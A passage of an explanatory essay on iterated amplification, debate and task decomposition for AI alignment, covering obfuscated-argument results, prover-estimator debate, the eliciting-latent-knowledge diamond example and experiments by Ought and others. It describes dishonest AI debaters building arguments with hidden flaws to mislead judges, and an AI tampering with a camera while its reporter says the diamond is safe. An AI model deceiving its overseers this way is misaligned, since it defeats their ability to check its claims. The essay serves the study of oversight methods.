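Christiano was still relatively optimistic about iterated amplification in August 2019, the month of Vaniver's follow-up. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* also records that MIRI thought approaches like his merely obscured the core difficulty of alignment, while Christiano wasn't yet convinced that such a difficulty existed.

The clearest setback came from experiments on debate, a related method in which two AIs argue before a human judge and break the question into smaller ones as they go. In tests with human debaters and judges, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate (*Debate update*, 2020).

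They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. If the debaters keep splitting the range, almost every small claim the judge checks will be true.

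Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. They were more worried that they could construct arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying, and that those arguments looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong, then argues that it supports their answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending the truth or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever they want.

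This is a serious problem for the honesty criterion. Every message can be in plain English and nearly every step correct, yet the conclusion can be false. Christiano had hoped that people could trust even intractably large arguments by exploring small parts of them. He and Barnes later called that hope "overly optimistic" and thought the problem might be an important limitation for iterated amplification as well as debate. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false.

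*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) solves part of this by changing who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether she thinks it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA example, Bob could give both claims low probabilities, and Alice would have to show that one of them was too low.

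Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computation than she does. For an honest Alice to win, her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that all have to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. The method rejects correct but unstable arguments like this one unless Alice can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed.

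The result makes debate safer but loses some correct answers. It is also a theorem about two opponents with set rewards, so it doesn't directly show that a team of cooperating assistants would notice this kind of flaw.

### Knowledge that comes only from training

By the end of 2021 Christiano's main concern had shifted. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he treated splitting tasks as a rough upper bound on what iterated amplification and debate can achieve, since every task the AI learns must break down into pieces a human can do. Some knowledge doesn't break down that way. For example, no series of simpler questions yields the height of the Eiffel Tower unless somebody goes and looks. People could split up the work of reading all the AI's training data, but the trained AI might know the height without being able to do any of that reading. In that case it couldn't serve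 as the assistant for those pieces.

Christiano had therefore become interested in having the training process write a reference manual for people, and scoring the manual by how well people predict things with its help. He thought this would extend what people could do, but that a text manual was hopeless in general. A neural network can contain a simulation with a billion numbers. A written version of that simulation would be much harder to search for, and a person who had it might be able to say where the atoms are but not where the people are.

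The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano then worked, developed this objection in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. Engineers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want it to report what the AI knows, but it might learn to say what a person watching the video would believe. To tell these two behaviors apart, they need training examples in which the video would fool that person but somebody else knows the truth.

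ARC assumed for the sake of argument that iterated amplification works as hoped, so that honest assistants teach people as much as they can. Their teaching supplies more of the needed examples, but the assistants can only learn through steps that people can follow. Ordinary training has no such restriction and may reach some of the same knowledge with much less compute. For instance, training a model to predict how a protein folds might take far less compute than training one that can explain why. With a similar amount of compute, the guard may therefore learn things that neither the people nor their assistants understand. If it uses that knowledge to tamper with the camera, a reporter that passed every test could still answer that the diamond is safe.

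Christiano thought the most severe difficulties were those that, like this one, remain even if amplification succeeds. Researchers are still working on the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest AI as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world.

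## Whether hard problems can be split into small pieces

A safe team of small workers is of little use if it can't do big jobs. In 2018 and 2019, Vaniver doubted that it could, because of an intuition that big thoughts need big contexts. Vaniver also called this an empirical question that experiments could make real progress on.

### Reports that nobody has read

Ten minutes of a person's time costs a few dollars, so engineers can afford to collect many examples of ten-minute work for training. Vaniver counted this as one attraction of small pieces, but thought the main reason to build advanced AI was to carry out megaprojects, such as curing cancer. Working out how one protein folds is a smaller project that might be part of curing cancer.

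In the plan, workers can share what they learn only through written questions and answers. If they have a lot to pass on, they spend much of their time writing and reading, and at some point they can't pass it on at all. For example, if an answer is limited to one page, or to what a person could write in ten minutes, no worker can return a 300-page report of detailed instructions.

A worker could assemble the report from sections that others wrote. But the worker who passes it upwards won't have read it, so bad sections could move through the system unnoticed, and nobody would oversee the plan as a whole. Splitting up the reading helps only partly. Suppose a worker can compare two pages in ten minutes. A 300-page report has 44,850 pairs, so checking every pair for contradictions would take about 7,500 hours. AI workers might make that practical, but they would still miss a mistake that shows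 only when someone considers three pages together.

Vaniver next argues that because questions go down a tree and answers come back up, workers on different branches can't talk to each other and may do the same work twice. Someone designing a car might consider each part separately, then revise each one after learning what the others require. A bigger battery makes the car heavier, for example, and a heavier car needs stronger brakes. In a tree, the worker on the brakes can't ask the worker on the battery about its weight. A worker above them both has to notice the conflict and send down new questions.

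Shared memory would partly solve the problem, because workers on different branches could read each other's notes. Vaniver thought most human reasoning needs something like shared memory, and gave the example of James Maxwell, who supposedly lost most of his memory with age and became much less productive even though he kept notes. (The story fits Michael Faraday; Maxwell died at 48.) But a worker who can write to a shared memory can influence others in ways that don't appear in its answer, which weakens the honesty criterion. Vaniver allowed that the restriction might be deliberate, since Christiano wanted a plan that works with almost any machine learning technique and so can impose few constraints.

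Eliezer Yudkowsky had posed a similar challenge in 2018, using the example of workers who invent Hessian-free optimization. He chose it because he thought no everyday metaphor would explain the method well enough for someone to use it, whereas acceleration can give someone who doesn't know calculus an idea of a second derivative. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day each would ever invent the wheel. The experiment Christiano hoped for would have to use other tasks, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

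### Creative insight and AlphaZero

In the thread under *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai asked whether iterated amplification could reproduce creative insight, as when a solution suddenly comes to mind after months of thinking about a problem. Wei Dai guessed that the brain builds up ways of thinking about the problem and uses them to guide a search. People can't observe most of this in themselves, so it's unclear how H could split it into questions.

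Christiano answered that copying human expertise was a different problem from matching reinforcement learning. Wei Dai then restated the objection, saying that reinforcement learning might eventually produce creative systems without copying anyone, and that iterated amplification would have to compete with those systems.

Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can learn to be creative, so can amplification, because H and the assistants can also search through possible solutions. Wei Dai thought this would be far too slow. Even a problem with 50 yes-or-no choices has about 10¹⁵ possible solutions. Christiano pointed out that AlphaZero faces the same difficulty and gets around it by searching a little, learning to imitate the result, and then searching deeper. Iterated amplification would search in the amplification step and learn to imitate the result in the distillation step.

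Wei Dai doubted that tricks learned on small problems would always help with larger ones, and gave an example involving strings of 0s and 1s that must pass some test. Suppose an AI can solve ten-digit problems using a trick that usually gives the first digit, which cuts the search from 1,024 strings to 512. H now needs a string of eleven digits, and asks one assistant to search those that start with 0 and another to search those that start with 1, so each has 1,024 strings to try. The trick doesn't help the assistants because H has already fixed the first digit, and H can't use it because H doesn't know what they have learned.

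Another commenter suggested that H first ask how likely each half is to contain a solution. An AI trained on such questions could point H to the right half, much as AlphaZero's network estimates which positions are promising. Wei Dai objected that this works only for tricks of a certain form, and that the AI might have learned a whole procedure for producing guesses. The commenter thought it would be enough if some tricks carried over, but wasn't sure this fully solved the problem. There might also be tasks that an unaligned AI could do but an aligned AI of similar ability could not.

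The comparison with AlphaZero also assumes a judge as reliable as the rules of a board game. One participant noted that the calculation that decides who has won uses the whole board, never makes a mistake and never depends on the network's output. A person overseeing a megaproject has none of these advantages. The participant proposed removing some of them from AlphaZero and checking whether its training became unstable.

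H could reduce the risk of harmful optimisation by limiting the search, but the solutions would be worse. Wei Dai expected such a system to lose to an AI that learns its own ways of searching in a series of complex virtual environments. Christiano didn't mind if amplification failed at anything reinforcement learning can't do, but otherwise he held to his demanding standard for the extra cost of alignment. If that cost grew with the square root of the AI's own cost, for example, it would add $1,000 (0.1%) to a $1 million AI and $10,000 (0.01%) to a $100 million one. The AlphaZero comparison explains how a search might become affordable, but it gives no reason to expect the cost of keeping the search safe to shrink as a share of the AI's cost.

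### What companies suggest

Critics of the plan cite companies, which already split up a great deal of mental work, as evidence against it. Engineers who design a complicated device have to keep explaining their parts to each other, because the best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software. If a hundred engineers each spent a tenth of the time on the device, nobody might understand it well enough to design it. Expertise is also hard to separate from the problem it is applied to. A business owner who knows contract law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though owners and lawyers have had centuries to learn how to work together.

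Production lines and competitive markets show that some problems split very well. The critics argue that a plan to align AI by splitting tasks needs nearly everything to split, including each part of the alignment problem, and that one part that doesn't could make the plan fail.

Defenders answer that copies of one AI would have less office politics than people with different interests. They add that designers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee. The critics reply that most employees are already trying to help, and that in a huge tree, persuasive but false ideas could spread even if every worker meant well. The defenders' point about training seems stronger than their point about politics, but somebody still has to find a good way for the copies to cooperate, and Ought's experiments suggest that this is hard.

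### Tests with people

Ought (2018) began with reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In seven one-hour online sessions, which tested only capability, groups of seven to ten people split up questions using a web app called Mosaic. Each person saw one small workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Participants discussed strategy in a chat but had no shared memory for the questions themselves. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

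A second experiment did give people shared notes. In Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles between September and November 2018. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a Google document and the code to the next. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players solved 4 out of 40 puzzles.

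Players still needed context, even with the notes. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress on self-contained jobs, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug was still there at the end, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it in such a complicated program.

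Solving four out of 40 puzzles is a better result than it sounds, because the players spent only about 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per puzzle, and one person might need that long. Most of the players also had little practice at working this way. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, and they didn't test safety.

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the checking of answers. Checking is often easier, as with a Sudoku, and the trees needed to produce answers had become extremely large. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new experiments, in which a judge had to decide what an album reviewer thought of the music but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to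 six questions, and whenever their answers differed, a new judge had to decide between them in the same way. Each judge saw only their own part of the tree.

This setup is relevant to safety because the judges had to resist someone who knew more than they did and wanted to mislead them. Ought hadn't yet shown that the judges could do so reliably. One tree ran for over two months, with 22 people working on 195 assignments, and never produced an answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies as they tried to win, but most of what they tried was too specific to album reviews. Ought's own staff also struggled to find good strategies.

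Ought (2020) then tried much smaller arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotes. Another expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and the method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely. Over 49 reviews, the method was right 69% of the time, compared with 55% when judges saw the claim alone. Ten of the 11 claims it accepted were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought also chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data, and under another rule accuracy fell to 55%.

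Some of the mistakes fit Vaniver's intuition well. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotes supporting it called them "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quote. Ought hoped larger trees would help with such cases. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), considered the results inconclusive and couldn't find any later ones.

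### Tests with language models

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, tried splitting up a task that takes people many hours. A simple program cut books into sections. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing between pairs of its summaries. They had to read only the material for one step. Without splitting, each training example would have cost over 50 times as much.

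Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries were rated 6 and just over 15% were rated 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the individual steps because errors built up across the steps. Training the model on the whole tree worked no better than training it on the first small part.

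The model had no general shared memory, but it was given summaries of earlier sections at the same level, a limited form of the sideways communication that Vaniver wanted. It still lost context. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asks the main character for her hand in a dance, its summary described a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried that it would miss details that seem unimportant until later in a mystery, and love or resentment that builds up through moments too small for any chapter summary. A better way of splitting the text might help with some of these problems, but they thought it might not help with all of them.

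The people training the model faced Vaniver's problem of the unread report. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so they couldn't tell if an earlier summary had got the book wrong. Someone with access to the whole tree can trace a fact back to the original passage, which helps with oversight, but they must first suspect that the fact is wrong. The experiment showed that people can usefully train a model on a task too long for them to check directly. It didn't test whether they would catch a model that was trying to deceive them.

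Splitting has worked best where people already know the steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, made one move. The model received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned its move and the new position. The calls shared no other memory.

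A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of making a million in a row. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several copies vote on each move, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. They also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. If each copy is right with probability p, a move needs a lead of k votes, and there are s moves, the chance of a perfect solution is at least:

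P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, this comes to 99.9%. With p = 0.99 it falls to about 34%, but requiring a lead of four votes instead of three raises it to about 99%. The formula assumes that copies err independently, which was nearly true here, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. The full system solved the puzzle without an error.

Voting was practical only because the steps were small. If each copy had to make a long series of moves, two copies would rarely agree on all of them, and the computation needed for voting would grow exponentially with the length of the series. With one move at a time, it grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

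This is good evidence that splitting can make a long, routine task reliable. The researchers tested the system's capability, but not what it would do if some of the copies had harmful aims. They also did the difficult part of splitting themselves, by deciding what counted as a step and supplying the strategy. Vaniver was worried about problems too large for one worker to describe to another, but a worker in this puzzle only had to pass on the positions of 20 disks.
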